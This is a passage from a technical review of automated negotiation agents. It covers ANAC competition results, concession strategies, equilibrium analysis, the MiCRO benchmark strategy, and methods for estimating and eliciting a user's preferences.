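To compare how readily the finalists gave way, Baarslag and colleagues had each of them negotiate with two simple opponents, a linear conceder and a hardliner. They measured concessions by the lowest utility *m* that an agent demanded for itself at any point:

concession rate = (1 − m) / (1 − f)

Here *f* is the agent's own utility from the opponent's favourite deal. The rate is 0% for an agent that always demands its best deal and 100% for one that offers the opponent's favourite deal. In the job example, the employer's favourite deal is worth nothing to the candidate, so a candidate that never asks for a utility below 0.6 has a rate of 40%.

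The next table combines these rates with the results of the final. The opponents' average is what the other seven finalists got on average against each agent, calculated from the published results for each pair.

| Agent | Own average | Opponents' average | Sum | Conceded to linear agent | Conceded to hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.749 | 0.609 | 1.36 | 4% | 62% |
| Gahboninho | 0.740 | 0.647 | 1.39 | 22% | 91% |
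| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.686 | 0.842 | 1.53 | 42% | 99% |
| Agent K | 0.681 | 0.703 | 1.38 | 23% | 44% |
| TheNegotiator | 0.680 | 0.723 | 1.40 | 7% | 100% |
| BRAMAgent | 0.680 | 0.658 | 1.34 | 14% | 64% |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.678 | 0.694 | 1.37 | 17% | 88% |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.617 | 0.635 | 1.25 | 24% | 67% |

HardHeaded conceded almost nothing to the linear agent. Across the finalists and five simple benchmark agents, concession rate explained 86% of the variation in utility against the linear agent, and agents that conceded less did better. Against the hardliner, agents that conceded more tended to do better, but concession rate explained only 20% of the variation. The hardliner accepted only its own favourite deal, so an agent that conceded most of the way still got nothing.

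IAMhaggler2011's negotiations produced the highest sum of both sides' utilities, but its opponents got most of the benefit. HardHeaded ranked only sixth by this sum. Baarslag and colleagues did not publish agreement rates or the deals' distance from the Pareto frontier, so the sum is the best available measure of efficiency, although it doesn't distinguish inefficient deals from failures to reach a deal.

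Two of the eight domains, Nice or Die and Energy, had a large effect on the ranking. The worst agent got at least 80% of the best agent's score in every domain except these two, where the two sides' interests conflicted most. Nice or Die alone accounts for more than half of HardHeaded's lead over IAMhaggler2011. ValueModelAgent never accepted a deal worth less than 0.7 before the discount, and it scored only 0.137 in Nice or Die and 0.037 in Energy. Without those two domains, it would have come second instead of last, with an average of 0.793 to HardHeaded's 0.797.

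Finding efficient offers was less of a problem. Agents could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, so Gahboninho, IAMhaggler2011 and Agent K made random offers near or above their target utility. Baarslag and colleagues question whether so many offers are realistic outside a tournament, where network delays could limit them. They suggest a minimum delay between offers in future competitions.

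### The exploitation cycle

Because the best concession curve depends on the opponent, an adaptive agent can do better than one with a fixed curve. Williams, Robu and colleagues tested the strategy behind IAMhaggler2011, which forecasts the opponent's concessions and sets its own rate of concession accordingly, in *Using Gaussian Processes to Optimise Concession in Complex Negotiations against Unknown Opponents*. The agent negotiated with six agents from the 2010 competition in three domains, each with and without a discount. Its average score was 0.492, and Agent K came next with 0.430. Chen and Weiss's agent, OMAC, also combines forecasts of the opponent's offers with adaptive concessions.

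However, an agent that gives more to stubborn opponents also rewards them for being stubborn. The 2011 results show how this helped HardHeaded. Each cell gives the average utility of the agent on the left.

| | Against HardHeaded | Against IAMhaggler2011 |
|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.576 | 0.913 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.611 | 0.776 |

If everyone used IAMhaggler2011, an agent could raise its average from 0.776 to 0.913 by switching to HardHeaded. But if everyone used HardHeaded, an agent would do better by switching to IAMhaggler2011, because an unfavorable deal is better than none. In a large population limited to these two strategies, HardHeaded would do better until about 80% of agents used it. At that point both strategies would average 0.64, below the 0.776 that everyone could get with IAMhaggler2011.

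The effect was strongest in the Energy domain, where two copies of HardHeaded never reached a deal. HardHeaded can do well there only if enough of its opponents yield.

Baarslag and colleagues describe the choice as between teaching and learning. A teacher holds firm so that its opponent adapts, while a learner adapts to its opponent. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, tried to work out which it faced. It first lowered its demand gradually to 0.9 and watched the opponent's offers. If the opponent seemed willing to concede or adapt, Gahboninho conceded almost nothing more. If the opponent was even more stubborn, Gahboninho gave way to avoid a breakdown. This strategy worked especially well in the 2011 qualifying round, which Gahboninho won with 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708.

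A tournament can also reward an agent for making its opponents do worse. Williams and colleagues built a "risk-seeking" version of their agent that valued a deal of utility *u* at u⁴. A guaranteed utility of 0.6 then counts as 0.13, while a 50% chance of 0.9 counts as 0.33, so the agent holds out for the better deal. Its average utility was 0.459, against 0.492 for the risk-neutral version, so a user who wants a good deal should prefer the risk-neutral one. But the other agents also did worse against the risk-seeking version, so its score on the competition's normalised scale, which compares agents with one another, rose from 0.846 to 0.887.

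### Would anyone switch strategy?

A tournament ranking shows how an agent did against one set of opponents. With empirical game theory, researchers use the same results to predict what would happen if the agents could change strategies. They measure each strategy's average score against every other strategy and against itself, then treat these averages as the payoffs of a game. A combination of strategies is an empirical Nash equilibrium if no agent could do significantly better by switching while the others kept theirs.

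Some games have no such equilibrium. In a two-agent game with the 2011 finalists, the best reply to Nice Tit-for-Tat, which returns its opponent's concessions, is Agent K, which scores 0.793. The best reply to Agent K is Gahboninho (0.744), and the best reply to Gahboninho is Nice Tit-for-Tat (0.716). The agents would keep switching among these three strategies. Every other pair of strategies eventually leads into this cycle, which does not include HardHeaded, the tournament's winner.

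A tournament with eight places has 6,435 possible mixes of the eight strategies. The researchers could calculate the result of each from the 64 averages in the table, without running them all. Starting from each mix, they repeatedly let the agent with the most to gain switch to its best alternative strategy. The share of starting mixes that lead to a given outcome indicates how likely agents are to end up there.

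| Strategies and domains | Result | Share of starting mixes |
|---|---|---|
| Top three strategies, all domains | Eight Gahboninhos | 92% |
| | Six HardHeadeds, two IAMhaggler2011s | 8% |
| All eight strategies, all domains | Seven Gahboninhos, one Nice Tit-for-Tat | 37% |
| | A cycle | 63% |
| All eight strategies, Energy only | Seven Gahboninhos, one HardHeaded | 100% |
| All eight strategies, Grocery only | Eight IAMhaggler2011s | 54% |
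| | A cycle | 46% |

Gahboninho does well here because an opponent gains nothing by being more stubborn. Two copies of Gahboninho average 0.713 each, and an agent that switched to HardHeaded would get 0.706, though it would still outscore the remaining Gahboninho, which would get only 0.574. Baarslag and colleagues conclude that Gahboninho was the most robust strategy of 2011, even though it came second. With all eight strategies and all domains, however, more mixes of strategies lead to a cycle than to the equilibrium with seven Gahboninhos, and HardHeaded has the highest score throughout that cycle.

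In the Grocery domain, most possible deals are far from efficient, so agents have to search widely. Stubborn agents often missed deals that were good for both sides. As a result, a population made up only of the more cooperative IAMhaggler2011 agents was stable in this domain, although HardHeaded could exploit IAMhaggler2011 on average across all the domains.

These results depend on which strategies the analysis includes. Williams and colleagues ran a similar analysis with their new agent, Agent K and an older version of IAMhaggler, using five-agent tournaments in the largest discounted domain. They found that 97.5% of mixes led to everyone using the new agent. But when they replaced the older IAMhaggler with a risk-seeking version of their new agent, the stable tournaments contained three or four risk-seeking agents, with risk-neutral agents in the other places. The new agent's strategy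 then came third in the 2011 competition, against opponents that had not been in the analysis.

The same problem arose in the 2022 competition, where agents could remember earlier meetings with an opponent. In *Learning in automated negotiation*, Renting (2025) analysed 427,500 negotiations among its 19 agents, 11 of which used that memory to change their behaviour. The learning agents had clearly better average scores than the others. Yet a strategy that learned nothing from earlier meetings formed an empirical Nash equilibrium, meaning that if every agent used it, none would gain by switching to another. Renting concludes that ranking agents by their average scores is not robust enough, but finds no clear alternative. Baarslag and colleagues had considered counting how many negotiations an agent won, but this would encourage agents to accept less for themselves to leave their opponents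 with even less.

Comparing learning and non-learning agents also doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the agents differed in other ways. ChargingBoul, for example, still ranked first in the unofficial rerun without learning.

### The 2025 results

In the 2025 main league, every entry played both as the "centre" agent, which negotiated a series of linked deals with "edge" agents one at a time, and as one of those edge agents. Aydoğan and colleagues report a tie for first place.

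| Agent | As centre | As edge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUFL | 0.714 | 0.084 | 0.399 |
| SAC Agent | 0.733 | 0.064 | 0.399 |
| UFunAtAgent | 0.686 | 0.078 | 0.382 |

The final score is the average of the two roles. SAC Agent was better in the centre and RUFL at the edge, but both did far worse at the edge than in the centre. One likely reason is that a centre agent can turn down one partner and still do well with the next, while an edge agent has only one negotiation. The final score is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do for a user who always has the same role.

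RUFL, from Rutgers University, builds a tree of possible future deals. Each branch is a possible result of the next negotiation, and it splits again for the one after that. To estimate what a branch is worth, RUFL gives each of its possible continuations a probability that rises with its value *v*:

probability ∝ exp(v / T)

The temperature T determines how much more weight the better continuations get. With T = 0.3, two continuations worth 0.8 and 0.5 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, so the branch is worth 0.72. RUFL searches only to a certain depth because searching the full tree would take too long.

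SAC Agent, from the University of Tehran, bases its concessions on elapsed time and uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method, to set how fast it concedes. Unlike RUFL, it treats each deal as if no others will follow, which saves computation but ignores opportunities in later negotiations. UFunAtAgent does the same, so two of the top three agents did not plan for later deals.

The ranking changed considerably between rounds. UFunAtAgent came third in the final after ranking 11th of the 12 finalists in qualifying, according to ANAC's *ANL 2025* (2025). ProbaBot was second in qualifying but finished outside the top three. In a June trial run listed by SCML (2025), the supply-chain league's website, a plain Boulware agent ranked 16th of 20 with 62% of the leader's score. Most entries therefore outscored a fixed concession curve, though two did worse.

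For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks in the supply-chain league relied on rules specific to running a factory instead of complex opponent models. AS0, which won the Standard track, based its minimum prices on expected production and storage costs, so that each contract should add to its profit. It scored 1.009, while the previous year's winner, PenguinAgent, scored 0.992. Three new agents tied for first in the OneShot track. CostAverseAgent tried to avoid losses, Rchan adjusted its demands to its estimate of the market, and AlmostEqualAgent tried to reach deals quickly by sharing the gains with its partners.

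A factory with many trading partners may gain more from buying the right quantity than from knowing exactly what each partner wants. But the results don't rule out that better opponent modelling would have helped, because the organisers compared complete agents. They didn't add an opponent model to a winner or remove one from a rival.

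## How did a strategy with no learning match the champions?

In *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022), Dave de Jonge tested an agent he named MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), which has no opponent model, forecasts or concession curve. It matched or beat the best agents from four ANAC competitions, and de Jonge took this as a sign that the competition's standard domains are too simple.

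### How MiCRO chooses its offers

Before the negotiation, MiCRO lists every possible deal from best to worst for itself. It then counts the different offers it has made, *m*, and the different offers it has received, *n*. On its turn it follows these rules:

- If m ≤ n, it proposes the next deal on its list.
- If m > n, it picks one of its earlier offers at random and repeats it.
- If the next deal is worth less than its reservation value, it also repeats an earlier offer.

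In effect, MiCRO makes the smallest concession it can when the opponent makes a new offer, and repeats one of its own earlier offers when the opponent repeats one. It accepts any offer that meets its reservation value and is at least as good as the worst deal it would currently propose. When m ≤ n, that worst deal is the next one on its list, so MiCRO is then following the next-offer rule from the section on acceptance.

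Suppose both sides in the job example use MiCRO and the candidate starts.

| Round | Candidate offers | Worth to employer | Employer offers | Worth to candidate | Candidate's next deal is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high salary, full remote | 0 | low salary, no remote | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | middle salary, full remote | 0.35 | low salary, half remote | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | high salary, half remote | 0.15 | low salary, full remote | 0.6 | 0.6 |

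After three offers each, the employer's offer is as good for the candidate as the candidate's own next one, so the candidate accepts. The deal is a low salary with full remote work, worth 0.6 to the candidate and 0.7 to the employer, which is the Nash point. If the employer starts, they reach the same deal after four offers each.

Between rounds 2 and 3, the candidate makes the misjudged concession described in the first section. A tit-for-tat strategy would not concede in return, but MiCRO treats the offer as a concession because it is new.

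MiCRO also reaches a deal with the employer who wants staff in the office. In that case, the two sides work down their lists until the candidate proposes the even split as its fifth offer, and the employer accepts. The candidate's agent follows the same rules with both employers and gets an efficient deal from each without identifying which one it faces.

### The tests against past finalists

De Jonge ran MiCRO against top agents from 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019 on the Genius platform, with the usual three-minute limit. Each pair negotiated at least three times in every domain, and more often where the results varied. The table shows each agent's average utility, first including negotiations against its own copy and then excluding them.

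| Opponents | Domains | MiCRO | Best rival | MiCRO without self-play | Best rival without self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four of 2012 | 9 from 2012 | 0.689 | 0.66 (AgentLG) | 0.663 | 0.66 (AgentLG) |
| Top three of 2013 | 18 from 2013 | 0.68 | 0.65 (MetaAgent) | 0.66 | 0.64 (MetaAgent) |
| Top three of 2018 | 18 from 2013 | 0.667 | 0.654 (Beta One) | 0.641 | 0.636 (Beta One) |
| Top three of 2019 | 12 from 2013 | 0.75 | 0.75 (Agent GG) | 0.75 | 0.75 (Agent GG) |

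MiCRO shared first place with Agent GG in the 2019 test, and with AgentLG in the 2012 test when self-play was excluded. Much of its lead in the 2012 and 2018 tests came from negotiations between two copies of MiCRO. In the 2018 test, two copies of MiCRO averaged 0.745 each, while two copies of Beta One averaged 0.708. When MiCRO and Beta One negotiated with each other, they scored almost the same, with MiCRO averaging 0.685 and Beta One 0.686.

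The 2018 and 2019 agents were tested under conditions they weren't designed for. The 2018 competition involved several parties, and the 2019 agents were built to work with only partial information about their own preferences. De Jonge gave the 2019 agents complete rankings. He also removed discounts and reservation values, and left out the larger domains because one agent, KakeSoba, crashed on any with more than 1,000 deals. The 2012 and 2013 agents are a fairer comparison because their designers built them for two-party negotiations with linear utilities.

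The game-theoretic results favour MiCRO more clearly than the averages do. In all four tests, if everyone used MiCRO, nobody would gain by switching to one of the other agents. In three of them, this was the only equilibrium in which both sides use the same strategy. In the 2018 test, everyone using Beta One was also an equilibrium, but each agent would get less than if everyone used MiCRO.

Two copies of MiCRO always reached a deal in the Energy domain, unlike two copies of HardHeaded. They took at most 80 seconds, even though the domain has 390,625 possible deals and each agent moves down its list one deal at a time. MiCRO saves time because it has no model to update.

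### Why the two lists meet at a good deal

Two MiCRO agents settle around the point where the tops of their lists first share a deal. In the job example, the candidate's and the employer's top three deals don't overlap, and their top fours share only a low salary with full remote work. Any deal that was better for both sides would be higher on both lists, so the lists would have shared it sooner. The agents can therefore find an efficient deal without knowing anything about each other's preferences.

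The first shared deals also limit how far an opponent can make MiCRO concede, provided that the opponent is "consistent". A consistent agent never proposes or accepts a deal after rejecting a better one, unless it has first proposed the better one itself. It also never rejects an offer at least as good as one it has already made. De Jonge gives the example of a seller who asks for $100, receives an offer of $75 and then asks for $50. This is inconsistent because the seller should at least try to get the $75 first.

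Against a consistent opponent, MiCRO never agrees to less than what de Jonge calls its balance value. In the job example, a candidate using MiCRO gets at least 0.6 from any deal with a consistent employer. Such a deal gives the employer at most 0.7, which is what it would get by using MiCRO itself. The same argument holds with the roles reversed, so among consistent strategies MiCRO is a best response to itself here. The argument is weaker when the lists first share two deals at once, because each side may prefer a different one.

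In 2024, de Jonge published a formal proof that MiCRO is optimal among consistent strategies under conditions that typically hold in the ANAC domains (cited in Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, 2025).

An efficient deal can still be lopsided, so MiCRO also requires a balanced domain, where the lists meet close to the best compromise. If an efficient deal has the same number of deals at or above it on both lists, its utilities are the two balance values. In the job example, the Nash point is fourth on the candidate's list and third on the employer's, so the domain is close enough to balanced.

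De Jonge checked the 35 domains used in 2012 and 2013. In 29 of them, both balance values were within 0.1 of the utilities at the Nash point, and in 20 they were within 0.05. He saw no obvious reason for this, but it gave MiCRO a nearly ideal stopping point in most of the domains.

Adding options that one side would never accept can easily upset the balance. Suppose the job example gains a fourth salary that the employer would never pay. This adds three deals, all of which the candidate ranks above a low salary with full remote work. The candidate can now make three more concessions that give up little and are worthless to the employer, while the employer keeps moving down its own list. They settle on a middle salary with full remote work, worth 0.8 to the candidate and 0.35 to the employer. The Nash point hasn't moved, because the two sides could never have agreed on the new deals. A candidate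 who knows that the employer uses MiCRO therefore has a reason to argue for more options before the negotiation starts.

### What it means for opponent modelling

Designers had tried many ways to model opponents in these domains, including Bayesian learning, Gaussian processes and wavelets, and agents that used them often won. De Jonge's tests show that an agent can score as well without any of them. The tests don't show whether the models helped the agents that used them, because he compared complete agents that also differed in how they conceded and when they accepted.

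The result fits the earlier finding by Baarslag and colleagues that even perfect knowledge of an opponent's preferences raised an agent's utility by only about 2%. But that experiment used the same general kind of domain, so the two findings together provide little evidence about harder negotiations.

De Jonge still considers opponent modelling essential to automated negotiation, but he criticizes the evidence for it. A decade after the first competitions, researchers were still using the linear domains as their default test, and agents trained with RLBOA, Bakker and colleagues' reinforcement-learning framework, also learned in domains of this type. He recommends testing new agents on something harder, such as the non-linear domains of 2014 or the game of Diplomacy. Researchers who keep to the linear domains should at least include MiCRO among the opponents, which is easy because the strategy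 takes only a few lines of code and has no settings to tune.

### Where MiCRO should fail

MiCRO cannot exploit an opponent that gives in easily. It keeps conceding as long as new offers arrive, even if the other side would soon have given it everything. De Jonge (2022) warned in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, which describes his entry in that year's competition, that the agent might not score very high in a tournament with weak agents, because its rivals could get more out of them.

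MiCRO came ninth of 19, against opponents that could remember it from earlier meetings and adapt to it specifically. *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation* contrasts this with 2013, when agents didn't know whom they were facing. Yet MiCRO was the non-learning strategy that formed an equilibrium in Renting's analysis of the 2022 agents, and in 2023 it came second of 15.

A stubborn opponent is a problem for MiCRO even when its demand is reasonable. Suppose the employer offers a low salary with full remote work and keeps repeating that offer. A candidate using MiCRO asks for a high salary with full remote work, then a middle salary, and then keeps repeating these two offers. It rejects the employer's offer, which is worth 0.6 to the candidate, until time runs out, and both sides end up with 0.3. Most of the acceptance rules that did well in the earlier tests would have accepted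 the employer's offer near the deadline.

An inconsistent opponent can do much more damage. Suppose the candidate starts and the employer knows roughly how the candidate ranks the nine deals. The employer opens with a low salary and full remote work, then offers these five deals in turn:

1. middle salary, half remote work
2. high salary, no remote work
3. low salary, half remote work
4. middle salary, no remote work
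5. low salary, no remote work

The candidate rejects all six offers because each is worth less to it than the deal it is about to propose. But each offer is new, so the candidate concedes every time. Its seventh offer is a low salary with half remote work, worth 0.3 to the candidate and 0.85 to the employer, who accepts. Along the way, the employer rejects the same deal it opened with, which is inconsistent. De Jonge considers it reasonable to assume that most agents are consistent most of the time. The trick is also risky, because an employer that misjudges the candidate's ranking could end up paying a high salary, with a utility of 0.3. An agent needs a good opponent model to exploit MiCRO safely.

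MiCRO also has to list and rank every deal, which is impossible in the largest 2014 domain, with 10⁵⁰ deals. It needs many offers too. If a person made ten offers in a domain with 1,296 deals, MiCRO would move about ten places down its list, which might be hardly any concession. De Jonge intended it as a benchmark for other agents, not for practical use or for negotiating with people.

### More than two parties

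With several opponents, MiCRO needs a rule for whose new offers to count. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered the highest count among the opponents, the average and the lowest. They chose the lowest, so that MiCRO never gets more than one new offer ahead of its most stubborn opponent. If it used the highest, two MiCRO agents would keep conceding in reply to each other while a stubborn third party waited for a deal that suited it. The average would cause a milder form of the same problem. If one opponent had made nine new offers and the other only one, MiCRO would still make six.

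This version could get stuck. Suppose Ann and Carl have each made one more new offer than Beth, so both repeat old offers while they wait for her. Beth is ready to concede, but she likes Ann's repeated offer better than her own next one and accepts it. Carl rejects it. Nobody has made a new offer, so the same thing can happen in every round. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by counting the first time an agent accepts a particular deal as a new offer, since accepting a deal is as much a concession as proposing it.

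They tested the agent in three-party negotiations with the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018, using ten scenarios from 2015.

| Agent | Average utility | Agreement rate | Average utility of deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 92.6% | 0.875 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 98.3% | 0.817 |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 89.6% | 0.881 |
| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 99.0% | 0.765 |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 may not be statistically significant. As in the two-party case, MiCRO scored lower than some rivals against soft opponents. Against two AgreeableAgents, it averaged 0.861, while PonPoko averaged 0.918.

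Three MiCROs formed an equilibrium, averaging 0.837 each, and so did three PonPokos, averaging 0.746. Mixing the two hurt both. MiCRO's worst result, 0.631, came against PonPoko and another MiCRO, and PonPoko got 0.615 in that group. AgreeableAgent2018 would have averaged 0.701 in MiCRO's place. PonPoko had the lowest agreement rate of the four agents, so missed deals probably explain much of the loss. When PonPoko stops making new offers, both MiCROs stop conceding too.

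## Can an agent bargain for a user whose preferences it only partly knows?

Most of the agents described so far knew exactly what every deal was worth to their own side. MiCRO needs only a ranking of the deals, but ranking thousands of deals is a lot to ask of a person. An agent that represents a real user has to work with less information or ask the user for more.

People have trouble stating a utility function even when they are willing to try. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?* (2017), point out that a person's preference between two deals can reverse depending on whether they look like gains or losses, often compared with what the person thinks the other side is getting. People also care about more than the terms, and are less likely to accept a deal if they feel they lost face, that the other side didn't listen, or that the talks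 damaged the relationship. Their preferences may also change over weeks or months, so an agent that relies on its user's old answers gradually stops representing that user.

### What a user can say instead

Users find it easier to compare a few concrete deals, or to state preferences that depend on a condition. For example, a job candidate might prefer a company car to a home-office allowance if she has to commute, but the allowance if she works from home. The linear utility function from the first section can't express such a preference. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, stores these conditional statements, each comparing deals that are otherwise the same.

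However, a CP-net doesn't record how much each issue matters. If the candidate says only that more salary and more remote work are better, the agent can't tell whether she prefers a low salary with full remote work to a high salary with none. Aydoğan and Yolum developed heuristics for negotiating with these incomplete orderings, as Yildirim, Sunman and Aydoğan (2023) note in *AhBuNe Agent*.

### From a ranking to a utility function

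In *Automated Negotiations Under User Preference Uncertainty*, Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2019) estimate a user's utility function from a partial ranking of deals. They use linear programming, which finds the best values for a set of unknown numbers under linear constraints. Each comparison in the ranking adds a constraint that the preferred deal must have the higher estimated utility.

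Suppose the candidate in the job example ranks three deals. She puts a high salary with half remote work first, a low salary with full remote work second, and a high salary with no remote work third. The agent knows that the values within each issue are evenly spaced, but it doesn't know the weights. If remote work has weight *w* and salary has weight 1 − w, the three deals are worth 1 − 0.5w, w and 1 − w. The ranking then requires *w* to be between 0.5 and 0.67. One way to choose a value in that range is to make the smallest gap *m* between neighbouring deals as large as possible:

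maximise m, subject to (1 − 0.5w) − w ≥ m and w − (1 − w) ≥ m

The solution is w = 0.57, close to the true weight of 0.6.

Ranking all nine deals would not narrow the range, because every weight between 0.5 and 0.67 gives the same order. The agent would still not know whether a low salary with half remote work, worth between 0.25 and 0.33, is better than the reservation value of 0.3. If the candidate said this deal was exactly as good as no deal, the agent could work out that w = 0.6.

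When the scores within each issue are also unknown, the program can treat the score of each value of each issue as a separate variable. A party-planning domain from the 2020 competition has 3,072 deals but only 23 such values, so a short ranking can reveal a lot if the user's preferences are additive. If the user's answers contradict each other, the program can allow some violations and minimise their total size.

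Tsimpoukis and colleagues tested their method in negotiations over energy within a cooperative. They report that the estimates quickly became accurate, even with very little information. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag instead model the user's utility with a Gaussian process in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*.

AhBuNe Agent, which won the 2020 competition, uses a simpler method. It numbers the ranked deals from worst to best and calculates the average position of the deals containing each value. If the averages for an issue's values differ a lot, it treats the issue as important. Yildirim and colleagues illustrate this with 20 plans for a party, numbered from 0 to 19.

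| Issue | Average position of plans with each value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Location | ballroom 2.3, dorm 4.3, party tent 12.7, party room 13.0 | 5.57 |
| Music | band 8.7, MP3 9.8, DJ 10.2 | 0.76 |

The agent concludes that location matters much more than music. That conclusion assumes that the values of the other issues are spread evenly through the list, which they aren't in this example. All nine plans with custom printed invitations use a party tent or a party room, so part of the apparent preference for those locations may be a preference for the invitations. Linear programming estimates the effects of all the issues at once and can sometimes separate them.

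### What did missing information cost in the competitions?

In the 2019 competition, each agent received a ranking of some of the possible deals, but the organisers scored it on the user's full utility function. AgentGG won with an average utility of 0.757, ahead of KakeSoba (0.743) and SAGA (0.732) (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2020, *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*). The lowest-scoring of the 21 agents averaged 0.32.

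The leading agents estimated their users' preferences in different ways. AgentGG used a frequency method. SAGA used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied candidate utility functions, favoring those whose rankings better matched the user's. winkyAgent, which had the highest average product of utilities, used gradient descent, adjusting its estimate in small steps to reduce the error.

Aydoğan and colleagues conclude that a partial ranking can be enough to reconstruct the useful part of a utility function. But they don't report how the same agents would have done with full information, so the results don't show how much the missing information reduced their performance. AgentGG averaged 0.75 in de Jonge's later tests, where it had complete rankings, but it faced different opponents in different domains.

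The 2020 competition let agents request more information. They started with a ranking of 10 of the 36 deals in the smallest domain and 75 of the 3,072 in the largest. An agent could then ask where another deal belonged in the ranking, with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.001 per question, depending on the session. Thirteen agents entered, and the table shows the five finalists.

| Agent | Average utility | Cost of questions | Final score |
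|---|---|---|---|
| AhBuNe Agent | 0.662 | 0.007 | 0.655 |
| Hamming Agent | 0.648 | 0 | 0.648 |
| Shine Agent | 0.659 | 0.019 | 0.640 |
| AgentKT | 0.664 | 0.030 | 0.634 |
| ANGELparty | 0.610 | 0 | 0.610 |

AgentKT got the best deals but came fourth because it incurred the largest penalty for asking questions. Hamming Agent asked none and still came second. The three agents that asked questions got more utility from their negotiations than the two that didn't, but they also differed in other ways. AhBuNe Agent, for example, reached a deal in only 52% of its negotiations, at an average utility of 0.86, while Hamming Agent reached one in 70%, at 0.75. Holding out was fairly safe in two of the four domains, where ending without a deal was worth about 0.6.

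AhBuNe Agent limited the total penalty for its questions to 0.05. Before a negotiation, it would ask about random deals if its ranking was too short, but the rankings in this tournament met its minimum length. It therefore asked only near the deadline, about the offers in which the opponent seemed to have conceded most. The opponent had already proposed these deals, so the agent had a good chance of getting one if the user liked it.

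### When is a question worth its price?

A question is useful only if the answer might lead to a better deal. Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (2015), assume that each question reveals the exact utility of one offer and costs the user *c* in time and annoyance. If U is the offer's unknown utility, they give the offer an index *z* that satisfies:

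E[max(U − z, 0)] = c

The left side is the expected gain from asking when the agent already has an offer worth *z*, and at this value of *z* the gain equals the cost of asking, *c*. If U is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected gain is (1 − z)²/2, so z = 1 − √(2c). A cost of 0.02 gives z = 0.8, and a cost of 0.08 gives z = 0.6. An agent that already has an offer worth 0.7 would gain 0.045 on average by asking, so it should ask if the cost is 0.02 but not if it is 0.08.

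When the agent doesn't know the value of several offers, it first asks about the one with the highest index. It stops asking when the best offer it knows is worth more than every remaining index. This rule comes from the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to "Pandora's problem", in which someone pays to open boxes containing unknown prizes and keeps the best one. An answer about one offer doesn't change the indexes of the others, so the agent needs to sort them only once each time it decides what to ask.

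The opponent may also reject an offer. If it accepts with probability *p*, and the agent expects a utility of *a* after a rejection, the agent replaces U in the formula with pU + (1 − p)a. In Baarslag and Gerding's example, an agent is buying software for a user called Alice near the deadline. Each question lowers utility by 0.2, and having no deal gives a utility of 0.2.

| Offer | Utility to Alice | Chance that the supplier accepts | Index |
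|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1 | 100% | 0.37 |
| B | 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 0.30 |
| C | 0.8 to 0.9 | 50% | 0.325 |

The agent should ask about A first. If A's utility is above 0.325, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks about C and proposes that. After subtracting the utility lost by asking questions, this plan yields about 0.35 on average, compared with 0.325 for asking only about C and 0.30 for asking only about B. A and B have the same average utility, but A might be excellent, and if it is poor the agent can still try C.

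In this model, an agent may propose or accept only offers whose exact utility it knows, which protects the user from a deal worse than her reservation value. But the rule makes the agent ask about C, which reduces utility by 0.2, even though it already knows C is worth at least 0.8. If the agent could propose C without asking, its expected utility would be 0.525, much higher than under the best plan with questions.

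Baarslag and Gerding tested the index in 200 simulated scenarios with ten possible deals each. When the utility penalty per question was between 0.1 and 0.7, the index rule did significantly better than asking at random, asking about everything, or asking about the offers with the highest expected value. With no penalty, it did as well as asking about everything. Above a penalty of about 0.65, an agent using the rule asked no questions and took the reservation value of 0.25. These penalties are high compared with the 2020 competition, where the penalty was at most 0.01 per question. The simulated users' utilities came from the distributions that the agent assumed, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent starts with wrong beliefs about its user.

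### Questions with partial answers

Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, let an agent propose deals whose utility it doesn't know exactly. It can also ask questions that only narrow the possibilities, such as whether a deal is worth more than 0.75. For each question, the agent works out the best sequence of offers after every possible answer, using a greedy method like the one described in the section on concessions. The value of the question is:

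expected utility of the best plan after the answer − expected utility of the best plan now

The agent subtracts the cost of each question from its value and asks the one with the largest positive difference.

In one example, Alice's agent can offer a neighbour battery capacity now or energy in 15 minutes. Suppose the battery deal is worth 0.7 to her, while the energy deal is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. The agent plans to offer the energy first because it averages 0.75, but it can ask Alice beforehand whether the energy deal is worth less than that. There is a 50% chance she says yes, in which case the average falls to 0.625 and the agent should offer the battery first. Switching gains an average of 0.075, but only if the neighbour would have accepted either deal. If the neighbour has an independent 50% chance of accepting each, the chance of accepting either one offered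 first is 25%, so the question is worth 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.075, or about 0.009.

If the battery deal were worth only 0.6, neither answer would change the plan and the question would have no value. A second question might still reveal that the energy was worth less than 0.6, but the agent considers only one question at a time, so it would never ask the first. Planning every possible series of questions would take too much computation.

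Baarslag and Kaisers tested the method in three small domains from the 2012 competition, with a utility penalty for each question. At every penalty level, it did better than agents that chose questions to divide the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible. When the penalty was less than 6% of the maximum utility, it also significantly outperformed an agent that asked nothing. But the simulated user always answered truthfully, and the agent was given the opponent's chance of accepting each deal. A real user's answers might depend on how the agent words the question.

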